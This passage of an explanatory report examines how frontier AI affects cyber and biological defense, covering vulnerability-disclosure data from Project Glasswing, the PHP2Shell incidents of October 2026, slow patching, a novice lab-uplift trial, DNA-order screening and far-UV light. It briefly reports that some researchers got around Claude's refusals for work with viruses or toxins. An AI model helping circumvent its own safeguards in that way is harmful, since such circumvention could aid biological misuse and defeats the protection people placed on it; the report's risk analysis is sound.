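The estimate is much smaller when the Glasswing firms are compared with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle and Intel. Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose about 40% relative to this group, and by Mosk's usual method, an effect of zero is just within the margin of error. This comparison has to end in May, because Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access in June without naming them. The shorter period may explain much of the difference, since the effect measured against the Chinese firms was also modest in April and May, at about 27% and 68%, and grew later. But the firms outside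 China could also use the other leading American models, so the smaller figure may be closer to what Mythos itself added.

The averages hide large differences between companies. These are some of Mosk's counts of disclosed flaws per month:

| Company | Access to Mythos | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From the launch | 100 | 178 | 592 |
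| Google | From the launch | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | From the launch | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | From the launch | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Unknown | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Huawei | Never | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Oracle was not a launch partner, but its disclosures grew faster than those of any other company in the table. Anthropic may have given Oracle access in June, or Oracle may have gotten similar results from other models. If it used other models, exclusive access mattered less than Mosk's main estimate suggests.

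### More flaws and no slower repairs

Disclosures of high-impact flaws grew to about two and a half times the earlier number, while total disclosures doubled, so the increase doesn't seem to come from companies reporting trivial flaws. The Glasswing firms also disclosed more flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on whether a user has permission to do something. Flaws that a firm's own staff had found rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32.

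Most of these flaws were probably new discoveries. Companies reserve a number for a flaw once they accept a report of it, and the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22. The median should have risen if companies had been clearing out old reports.

Mosk also found that the Glasswing firms repaired flaws about as fast as before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. He used flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to software makers, had reported to the firms on known dates. Linux distributions, which package free software for users, also kept up, although they had no access to Mythos. They still shipped a repair for half of the flaws in Glasswing products within a day of publication.

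These measurements leave out flaws that have not yet been repaired or disclosed, possibly a great many. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms, and at that rate one month's finds would take about 21 months to publish. This comparison is rough, because the partners also searched other people's code and disclosures rose sharply in the summer. In Cosandal and colleagues' model, discovery and repair are separate bottlenecks, and the Glasswing firms' bottleneck may already have shifted from discovery to repair.

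Other software may have benefited indirectly. Many independent researchers earn money by reporting flaws to large companies, and they didn't have Mythos. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Mosk points out that part of the decline may have begun before the launch. If attackers look for easy targets in the same way, they may move to other companies' code too.

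### What attackers did with the extra information

Attackers also learn about a flaw when it is disclosed, and they can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share of flaws that were zero-days, meaning attackers were already exploiting them when they became public, fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large firms outside China.

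The Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, so Mythos does not appear to have prevented more than half of the attacks. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall simply because firms disclose more flaws. If a company discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, the share is 1.4%. If its AI then finds 1,000 more that no attacker knew about, the share falls to 0.7%, even though attackers still exploit 14.

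Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established." It is based on very few cases, since attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication in the period he studied. The count of exploited flaws is precise enough to rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms, but not to detect a moderate rise or fall. He also expects any benefit to take time, because attackers had prepared most of that summer's zero-days before the launch.

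Researchers often publish code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. The number of Glasswing flaws with such code rose by about two thirds relative to the large firms outside China, roughly in proportion to the number of flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed. Attackers didn't use more of the code, however. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. This is reassuring only while their capacity stays limited, and cheap AI could remove the limit by doing their work for them.

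His data also don't show whether customers install a repair, only when the software maker publishes it. The participants, which Anthropic chose, are among the richest and most skilled defenders in the world, so a hospital or small software company with the same model might achieve much less.

The most serious limit of Mosk's study as evidence about a world with many general AI systems is that its defenders had Mythos before attackers had a comparable model. Project Glasswing resembles the early access that Commey modeled, which helps little once a hostile group can train an equally good system. Mosk expects the outcome to depend on the two sides' relative capabilities once attackers have comparable models. His study is good evidence that AI helps skilled defenders find flaws, but it doesn't show that they would win against attackers with the same AI. Even with exclusive access, they did not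 measurably reduce the number of successful attacks in six months.

### What happened in Black October

*PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by the security company Hacktron, covers five incidents that became public between October 16 and 23, 2026.

| Affected system | Repair | Known attacks by early November |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, a language that about 70% of websites use | October 21 | Millions of attempts, few confirmed break-ins |
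| Brotli, a program that compresses data | October 21 | Some exploitation, with few public details |
| Plex, a server for home media | Early August | Attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency |
| GitLab, a platform for software development | October 21 | None reported |
| Certificates from the company eMudhra, which prove a website's identity | Google's browser Chrome blocked the weak keys within two hours | None reported |

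The two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm. When PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data, it stops and jumps to its cleanup code, which treats the half-finished data as complete. An attacker can exploit this with a carefully designed web request and run their own program on the server. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), the maintainers had known about the weakness for two years but did not consider it urgent and couldn't settle on a fix that would keep third-party extensions working.

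AI made the weakness usable. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarizes reporting by WIRED, says that people identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif built working attacks by combining OpenAI's models with human expertise. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools. A Wiz researcher said that no human attacker could have used the bug before.

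This gave defenders a head start of more than two months, but the secret leaked just before it ended. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that someone attacked one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks, on October 17. Nobody knows how the attacker learned of the flaws. On October 20 a forum user published some details, and the next day the maintainers released the fix as planned. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution.

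### Many attempts, few break-ins

Five days after the announcement, SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* still found no public report of a successful attack on a real organization. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that attackers used the flaws against a European government agency. The same day, however, researchers reported that a group had taken complete control of 24 of Palo Alto Networks' firewalls in four countries, two of them at an organization affiliated with the US government. In November, the company Check Point also reported attacks on organizations in several countries, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026).

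Successful attacks were rare partly because PHP2Shell is hard to use. The attacker has to know how the server's memory is arranged, which depends on the exact version of PHP, its extensions and the website's own software. Operating systems also shuffle the locations of programs and data in memory to make such attacks harder. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) says many of the public attack programs were "vibe coded" (written by AI with little checking) and did not work reliably on real systems. Attacks on Brotli had similar problems. When the security firm ELLIO repeated one recorded attempt 50 times in its laboratory, the last step failed every time.

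Hacktron tested whether AI models could overcome this difficulty. Leading closed models adapted the PHP attack to a new target within hours, but none of the open models it tested succeeded. This is the most direct evidence on open-weight models from that month, and it suggests that their lag behind closed models gave defenders some protection. The result comes from one company's test of one flaw, and Hacktron expects the gap to narrow. The difficulty itself may not last, because the security firm Trail of Bits says it already has an unpublished attack that works on standard servers with the usual protections switched on.

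The researchers who investigated the firewall attacks found signs that the group had used AI to build some of its tools, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack program. None of these accounts traces a successful attack to an open-weight model. Black October shows that AI can help defenders uncover old and dangerous flaws and that attackers respond within minutes, but it provides little evidence about how much AI helped the attackers.

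### Lambert's reassessment

The events led Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, to reconsider an argument he had made a few weeks earlier. He had claimed that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, "the world would have been more or less fine." He thought the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had since matched Mythos's ability, and that very little had changed even though its weights had been public for over a month. He had expected an open Mythos to cause more incidents, but not a completely new kind of danger.

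Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his earlier view but is nervous about it. He now expects an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software, and he no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for that. He still thinks people are good at muddling through such problems. To show that harm takes more than a flaw, he describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site.

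A month with few reported break-ins is weak evidence that few occurred, though. Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded a security company, told Information Age in *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually become known weeks or months later. In Mosk's data on exploited flaws in the Chinese firms' products, many of them routers and cameras, the first public evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after the flaw was published.

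Hacktron's experiment raises a second problem for Lambert's argument. If Mythos could have adapted the PHP attack and open models could not, GLM-5.3 was not a good stand-in for Mythos, and its harmless first month is weak evidence of what an open Mythos would have done. Hacktron doesn't specify in its review which open models it tested, so this is only a possibility.

### Who repairs open-source code

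The PHP Foundation, which maintains software that most of the web depends on, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, volunteers did much of the repair work on older versions. Companies with powerful AI can find flaws in such a project much faster than its maintainers can fix them.

Anthropic's support for Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Credits help people find flaws and write possible repairs, but they don't pay a maintainer's salary. The PHP case suggests that money for people may be more useful at this point, since the maintainers had known about the underlying weakness for two years and had not agreed on a repair.

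Some organizations shipped repairs quickly. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists repaired packages from Ubuntu, Debian, Alpine and Red Hat a day after the announcement, including some for old versions of PHP that the PHP project no longer supports. Only one of Red Hat's supported packages still lacked a repair. This fits Mosk's finding that Linux distributions usually ship repairs within a day.

AI may also reduce the number of flaws that maintainers have to repair. On October 22, Anthropic reported that it had checked over 100 open-source libraries with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program always meets a stated requirement. The checks found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed. Such proofs could bring some programs close to the state in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where no flaws remain for attackers. However, a proof covers only the requirements someone has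 written down, and it doesn't protect computers that still run the old version of the program.

### Organizations that patch late

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is mainly about organizations that rely on old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. Many of them escaped attack because they weren't worth an attacker's time. For example, a criminal who could extort $5,000 from a small company wouldn't spend $10,000 on skilled labor to break in. On Zero Energy, a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168. If criminals had a model with similar costs and only one attempt in twenty worked, a break-in would cost them $3,360, and the small company would become a profitable target.

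Faster discovery can also make these organizations less safe, because disclosing an existing flaw saves attackers the work of finding it. Suppose a company uses the products of one average Glasswing firm and installs every repair 30 days after publication. Before Mythos, the firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month, so the company had about 29 publicly known, unrepaired flaws at any time. At 65 disclosures a month, it has about 65. To get back to 29, it would have to install repairs within about 13 days.

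PHP2Shell showed how slowly most people patch, even when governments and newspapers tell them to hurry. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that after almost a week, only about a quarter of the PHP services that reveal their version were running a repaired one, and 32.5 million were still vulnerable. About 4.3 million services received the update on each of the first two days after its release, but by the following Monday the rate had fallen to about 346,000 a day.

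Many owners had no easy way to update. Of the roughly 43 million services that reveal their version, about 24 million ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which the PHP project published no finished release, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Only 8.8 million of the vulnerable services could simply switch to a fixed version. At 346,000 services a day, updating even these would take another 25 days. These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, because Linux distributions often fix an old version without changing its number.

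The security company Wiz saw faster progress in its own data, where the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell by about 67% in the first week. But nearly half of the affected organizations still had at least one vulnerable machine, and an attacker may need only one to get into the rest of the network. Some organizations didn't know where to look, because PHP also runs inside firewalls and other products that their owners don't think of as web servers. By October 28, the Dutch cybersecurity agency was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and was still investigating 354.

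Even careful people made mistakes when installing repairs. Alpine Linux, an open-source project, tried to protect its GitLab server against an earlier flaw but installed version 19.3.4 instead of 19.3.5. Attackers targeted the server a few days later. Alpine then installed a newer version, but this still didn't fix the flaw, because GitLab's repair was in a modified copy of the programming language Ruby and Alpine used the standard one. Alpine found no evidence of a break-in but could not rule one out, so it rebuilt the server and reset every password. Plex users had an easier task because their repair had been available for more than two months when the attacks began, but many still hadn't installed it.

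A few strong defenders can protect some of the weak ones. Cloudflare activated a filter against PHP2Shell about nine hours before the official announcement, including for non-paying customers, so a small website could get some protection without doing anything. Chrome likewise blocked the weak eMudhra keys for all its users. This works when the traffic passes through a company that knows about the attack. It doesn't help a forgotten machine connected directly to the internet, and a filter can stop only the forms of attack it recognizes.

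The British government's warnings about these organizations became more urgent during the year. In October 2025, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, predicted a split between those who can use AI for defense and a "whole swathe of the economy" that can't, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. He expected a painful correction, followed by a much better situation. In November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents could come within months. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that he blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap" rather than new attack methods invented by AI.

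The NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026 support him. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of real accounts. Fixing software flaws faster would not stop either of those.

In December, Peter Haigh extended the warning to every organization in a statement for the NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), because progress in the leading models changes the risks for all of them. But some owners cannot respond by patching, because their machines run software versions that nobody supports any longer. O'Reilly expects attackers to target those machines for a long time.

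## Trials and engineering tests in biology

Some owners of old computers can't fix security flaws because nobody makes security patches for those machines any longer. When a new pathogen appears, everyone lacks a fix until a vaccine or drug arrives. This is one of the main reasons to expect attack to have a larger advantage in biology than in computer security.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) proposes a widely used way to organize the possible defenses: delay attackers' access to dangerous pathogens, detect any outbreak early, and defend people by preventing infection. His argument doesn't depend on AI, since he thought cheap synthetic DNA and published research would be enough to create the danger.

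### Why biology seems to favor attack

A contagious virus copies itself, so the size of an attack depends very little on the attacker's budget, and the ratio of costs appears to heavily favor the attacker. Esvelt points out that COVID-19, a comparatively mild pandemic, killed more people than any nuclear device has.

In 2022, he estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to assemble a virus from a published genetic sequence. They did not know which virus to make, because no one had credibly identified one that would start a new pandemic. If researchers published a list of such viruses, he argued, one skilled person could start more pandemics at once than occur naturally in a century.

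Very few of these people would want to. States have little use for a weapon that spreads slowly and can't be aimed, and Esvelt thinks most extremists want to coerce somebody, which requires credible threats. He worries most about people he calls zealots, who want mass death and can't be deterred by threats of punishment. A trained virologist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo started its biological weapons program in 1990.

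Skeptics reply that information is only a small part of what an attacker needs. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which summarizes an article in The Guardian, reports that specialists think a biological weapon also requires advanced knowledge, special equipment and materials that are hard to obtain. In it, Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, says that AI amplifies existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. On this view, the most immediate danger comes from organizations that already have laboratories and trained staff. In September, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers tried to use its model Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some of them got around the model's restrictions after it refused. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare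 for pandemics, so the cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon.

Esvelt doesn't consider a catastrophe inevitable "or even especially likely." He also thinks defenders have an advantage that software makers lack. An air filter removes particles of a certain size whatever their genes, so one barrier can stop many different pathogens, including new ones.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on how much AI helps an attacker comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.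 For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and in how to use AI models.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

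The other results look somewhat better for AI. The group with AI did better in four of the five tasks. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made people anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

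The trial would probably have missed a moderate effect on the main outcome, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A very large effect is easier to exclude, because their estimate for the three central tasks has an upper limit of 2.35, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 15%.

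Participants with access to the models became less impressed with them over the weeks, while those without access grew more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description.

### Whose mistakes held the novices back

Later analysis has weakened the idea that poor manual skill was the whole problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations and notebooks of the group with AI. They looked at the task with the most planning, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting any physical work. Sixty of the 77 participants got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis judged 56 of those requests correct. Twelve participants eventually succeeded, so nearly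 four in five of those 56 seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and twelve of them (41%) succeeded. The AI models had often given bad advice at this stage, which takes no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

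If all 60 had started with a correct plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite bad advice were likely more careful than the rest, and it covers only one task. Still, it suggests that the trial measured the weaknesses of mid-2025 models as well as the difficulty of laboratory work, and those weaknesses are disappearing quickly.

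Researchers also dispute how much protection inexperience gives. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Jia and Rodriguez both write for SecureBio, an organization that Esvelt co-founded to work on biological threats, so their views and Esvelt's are not independent.

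Participants in the trial didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attack harder. But a real attacker could have more than eight weeks, or could recruit someone with a degree, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is even less informative about general AI, which by definition could plan the work as well as a skilled human and might also run laboratory robots. No published trial of this kind has yet used models from 2026.

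### What experts expected

A few months before the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with excellent records in forecasting, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change under various assumptions about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

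| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

If the yearly risk stayed at 1.25% for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12%. At 0.4% it would be about 4%.

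OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists by April 2025, according to a test the institute ran with SecureBio, though most of the experts had not expected AI to do so until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a risk of 1.5% once AI reaches that level. However, o3 was one of the models Hong's novices could use, and it didn't help them much, so the test probably measures something less dangerous than the experts assumed.

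The institute later asked forecasters about the trial. They had expected AI to help more than it did, and most lowered their estimates for 2028 slightly when they learned the result. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely. In these forecasts, the risk grows more slowly than the uplift, perhaps because most people who could make a virus don't want to.

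The estimate of 0.4% assumes the safeguards in the last row of the table: closed weights, protection against users who try to trick a model into helping, and a legal duty for DNA companies to check orders and customers. A group that trains its own general AI avoids the first two, and only the DNA checks would still affect it, so the estimate doesn't apply to a world with many such groups.

### Delay by screening DNA orders

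Anyone who wants to build a virus from its sequence needs the DNA, and most laboratories buy it. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Esvelt estimated that secure screening by every supplier could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold.

The software works well on familiar threats. In a blind test by NIST, the American standards agency, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 97% of all sequences correctly, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. But even a small error rate creates a lot of work. If one order in 100,000 is dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, somebody has to review about 1,000 false alarms for each real threat.

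AI can also make dangerous proteins harder to detect. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available design software to create versions of dangerous proteins with different sequences that might still work. Screening tools could not reliably detect these versions, and thousands got through. The team, which included people from DNA companies and makers of screening software, then developed and deployed fixes that greatly improved detection. A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that the fixed tools mostly held up in a harder test, but it also calls for new approaches.

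This repair is the closest thing in biology to a software patch. The defenders looked for the weakness before any known attacker used it, and suppliers could install the repair without waiting for a factory or a vaccination campaign. The same cycle of finding and repairing a weakness can repeat whenever design software improves. Some disguised proteins that a screening tool misses may not have worked anyway, so the number of missed designs may overstate the number of real threats.

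Screening software only helps if suppliers use it. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set the goal that more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers by 2030, and that 90% recognize dangerous orders in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. At 80% coverage, an attacker who has to guess would find that four in five suppliers check his order, and any of them could report him to the police. If he knew which suppliers might let it through, screening by the rest would hardly matter.

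On November 5, 2026, the United States adopted a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must use tested software, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will have to block any job that an approved screening tool hasn't authorized. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It doesn't bind a hostile group with its own money, and suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would extend the screening requirement to the whole market.

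Esvelt also wants to delay the spread of knowledge. He proposes a treaty against experiments that test whether a virus could cause a pandemic, by analogy with the ban on nuclear tests. According to a study he cites, a typical advance in biotechnology takes one year to reach other laboratories, about five to reach undergraduates and 12 or 13 to reach high school students. Defenders could use this lag as they could use the one between closed and open AI models. AI tutors would presumably shorten the lag. The treaty would also be much less useful if a general AI could work out for itself which viruses are dangerous.

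### How much transmission defenders have to block

Epidemiologists describe how fast a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If R is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. Suppose defenses such as masks and clean air block a share b of all transmission. The new reproduction number is

R × (1 − b)

An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would infect R others without defenses, defenders have to block more than 1 − 1/R of transmission. That threshold is a third for a disease with an R of 1.5, two thirds for an R of 3, and 90% for an R of 10.

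This standard is much easier to meet than the one for software, where an attacker who finds a single flaw that everyone else missed may get in. Here defenders can fail to stop nearly a third of infections and still end the outbreak. They can also reach the threshold by combining several weak measures, because the effects multiply. Two measures that each block 40% of transmission leave 36% of it and an R of 1.08, so the outbreak still grows slightly. A third such measure lowers R to 0.65.

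Cleaning indoor air also makes the number of attackers matter less. If ten groups each release a different respiratory virus with an R of 3, air cleaning that blocks 70% of transmission makes all ten outbreaks shrink, whereas each virus may need its own vaccine. More releases still infect more people before the outbreaks die out, and none of this works unless the air cleaning is in place.

### Detection a week or a month late

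Hospitals may notice a new disease only when many people are ill. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in sewage from airports and aircraft every day and looking for anything that grows exponentially. This would find a pathogen that nobody knew to look for, including one designed to cause no symptoms at first. In 2022, he estimated the cost at under $1 billion a year for all 328 ports of entry to the United States, or as little as tens of millions a year for a basic system at the world's main air hubs. He expected sequencing to become cheaper.

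To see how much early detection helps, assume that a fast-spreading respiratory virus has an R of 3 and that each new infection comes a little under five days after the one that caused it. These values are invented, and they make the number of new infections double every three days. Assume also that there are 100 infections when an ideal system would have raised the alarm, and that defenders block 70% of transmission from the day they find out, which reduces R to 0.9.

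| Delay in detection | Infections when defenders act | Time to get back down to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – |
| One week | About 500 | About 10 weeks |
| 30 days | About 100,000 | About 10 months |

The outbreak shrinks far more slowly than it grew, so every day of delay adds about ten days of restrictions. Stronger measures would shorten the restrictions. Blocking 90% of transmission would lower R to 0.3 and bring even the outbreak in the last row back to 100 infections in about four weeks, but few societies could keep up such strict measures for long.

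An attacker could eliminate much of the warning time by infecting many people at once. Esvelt expects a deliberate release to involve several airports. At the same doubling time, an outbreak that starts with 100 infected travelers is almost three weeks ahead of one that starts with a single case. Sewage monitoring also can't detect a pathogen until it makes up a measurable share of the sample. Esvelt estimates the cost of the system, but not how many people would be infected by then.

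The usual next step after detection is to trace and isolate the contacts of infected people. Esvelt expects even the best contact tracing to fail against a virus like influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it. Identifying who released a virus is a separate problem and takes much longer.

### Vaccines arrive late

Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus's genome, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it take far longer. The official American and G7 plans that Esvelt discusses aim for a vaccine 100 days after sequencing. A hundred days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, it had infected a quarter of the US population and as much as half of Europe's.

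Even meeting that goal would therefore be far too late if nothing else slowed the virus. The table shows how many people the same hypothetical virus would infect in the latest round of transmission 100 days after the first 100 infections.

| Share of transmission blocked | R | New infections per round after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | The virus runs out of people to infect |
| 50% | 1.5 | About 500,000 |
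| 60% | 1.2 | About 4,600 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 11 |

Masks and clean air would have to block two thirds of transmission to end the outbreak, but blocking 60% would keep infections so low that a vaccine on day 100 would still protect nearly everyone. AI could also shorten the 100 days, mainly by speeding up trials and factories, since designing the vaccine already takes only a day.

Esvelt thinks the only reliable defense is to keep people from being infected. He recommends developing vaccines and drugs as well, but doesn't want to rely on them at all. There is still no HIV vaccine after decades of work, and a skilled attacker could change a virus to escape publicly known vaccines and drugs.

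### Protective equipment and germicidal light

A society can survive a very deadly pandemic if it still has food, water, electricity, police and medical care. Esvelt calculates that the workers who provide these, along with those in critical manufacturing, make up just over 10% of the American population. He wants governments to stockpile respirators for all of them. Each would have a battery-powered pump to blow filtered air into the mask and would need to be comfortable enough to wear all day.

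Esvelt illustrates the protection with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known. Someone who shares a small room with a patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of the virus. A powered respirator in perfect condition with a good filter would reduce this to between one and six. That protection is excellent but perhaps not enough, and the wearer could still be infected by touching the outside of the mask while removing it. Esvelt wrote that suitable equipment didn't yet exist at an affordable price, but he saw no need for fundamental advances to produce it.

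Giving respirators to workers who make up a tenth of the population does very little to stop the virus. If these workers meet other people as often as everyone else does, protecting them perfectly reduces R only from 3 to about 2.7. The respirators let them keep society running during the outbreak, but need to be combined with a measure that reduces transmission for everyone.

Esvelt proposes using far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths between 200 and 230 nanometers, to kill viruses and bacteria in the air and on surfaces. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that it hardly gets past the outermost layer of the skin or the film of tears on the eye. Each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimeter (mJ/cm²) removes about 90% of the infectious pathogens. In safety studies, rats showed no visible eye damage after 3,500 mJ/cm², and hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after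 66 weeks of regular exposure.

When Esvelt wrote, the main American exposure limit for skin was 478 mJ/cm² a day, or about 1 mJ/cm² per minute over eight hours. A lamp that stays within this limit would need one or two minutes to remove 90% of the pathogens from the air around people. Esvelt hopes for the same reduction within seconds. A lamp that delivered 1 mJ/cm² every ten seconds for eight hours would exceed the limit about sixfold, though air near the ceiling could safely get more light than the people below. His plan therefore depends on further safety studies that would justify a higher limit. He also warns that strong lamps produce ozone, which must be kept at safe levels.

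These figures measure how quickly light kills pathogens, not how many infections it would prevent. People also infect each other at home, outdoors and in close conversation. Suppose 60% of transmission happens in buildings with lamps and filters, and the equipment blocks 90% of that. It then blocks 54% of all transmission, and R falls from 3 to 1.38. If masks and testing block 30% of what remains, R falls to 0.97, just low enough for the outbreak to shrink. Lamps and filters would not affect a disease that spreads through blood or sex, such as HIV.

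Unlike most other preparations, clean air pays for itself in ordinary years. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or about $2,000 per worker. Employers might install lamps to reduce sick leave, and the lamps would already be running on the day of an attack. Detection speed would then matter much less, because the lamps would slow the outbreak from the first case.

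The delay in biology comes mostly from building and installing things, and better designs from AI don't remove it. Even if thousands of aligned systems improved filters, lamps and vaccines, people would still have to install the filters and lamps in millions of buildings. The pace would depend largely on public funding. If general AI becomes cheap before that work is finished, defenders will face the first attacks with only what they have installed by then.

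### Mirror bacteria

These defenses might fail against at least one proposed organism, the mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost exclusively one of them. Chemists can already make some molecules in the opposite form, which could be useful as drugs. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such molecules and could reproduce.

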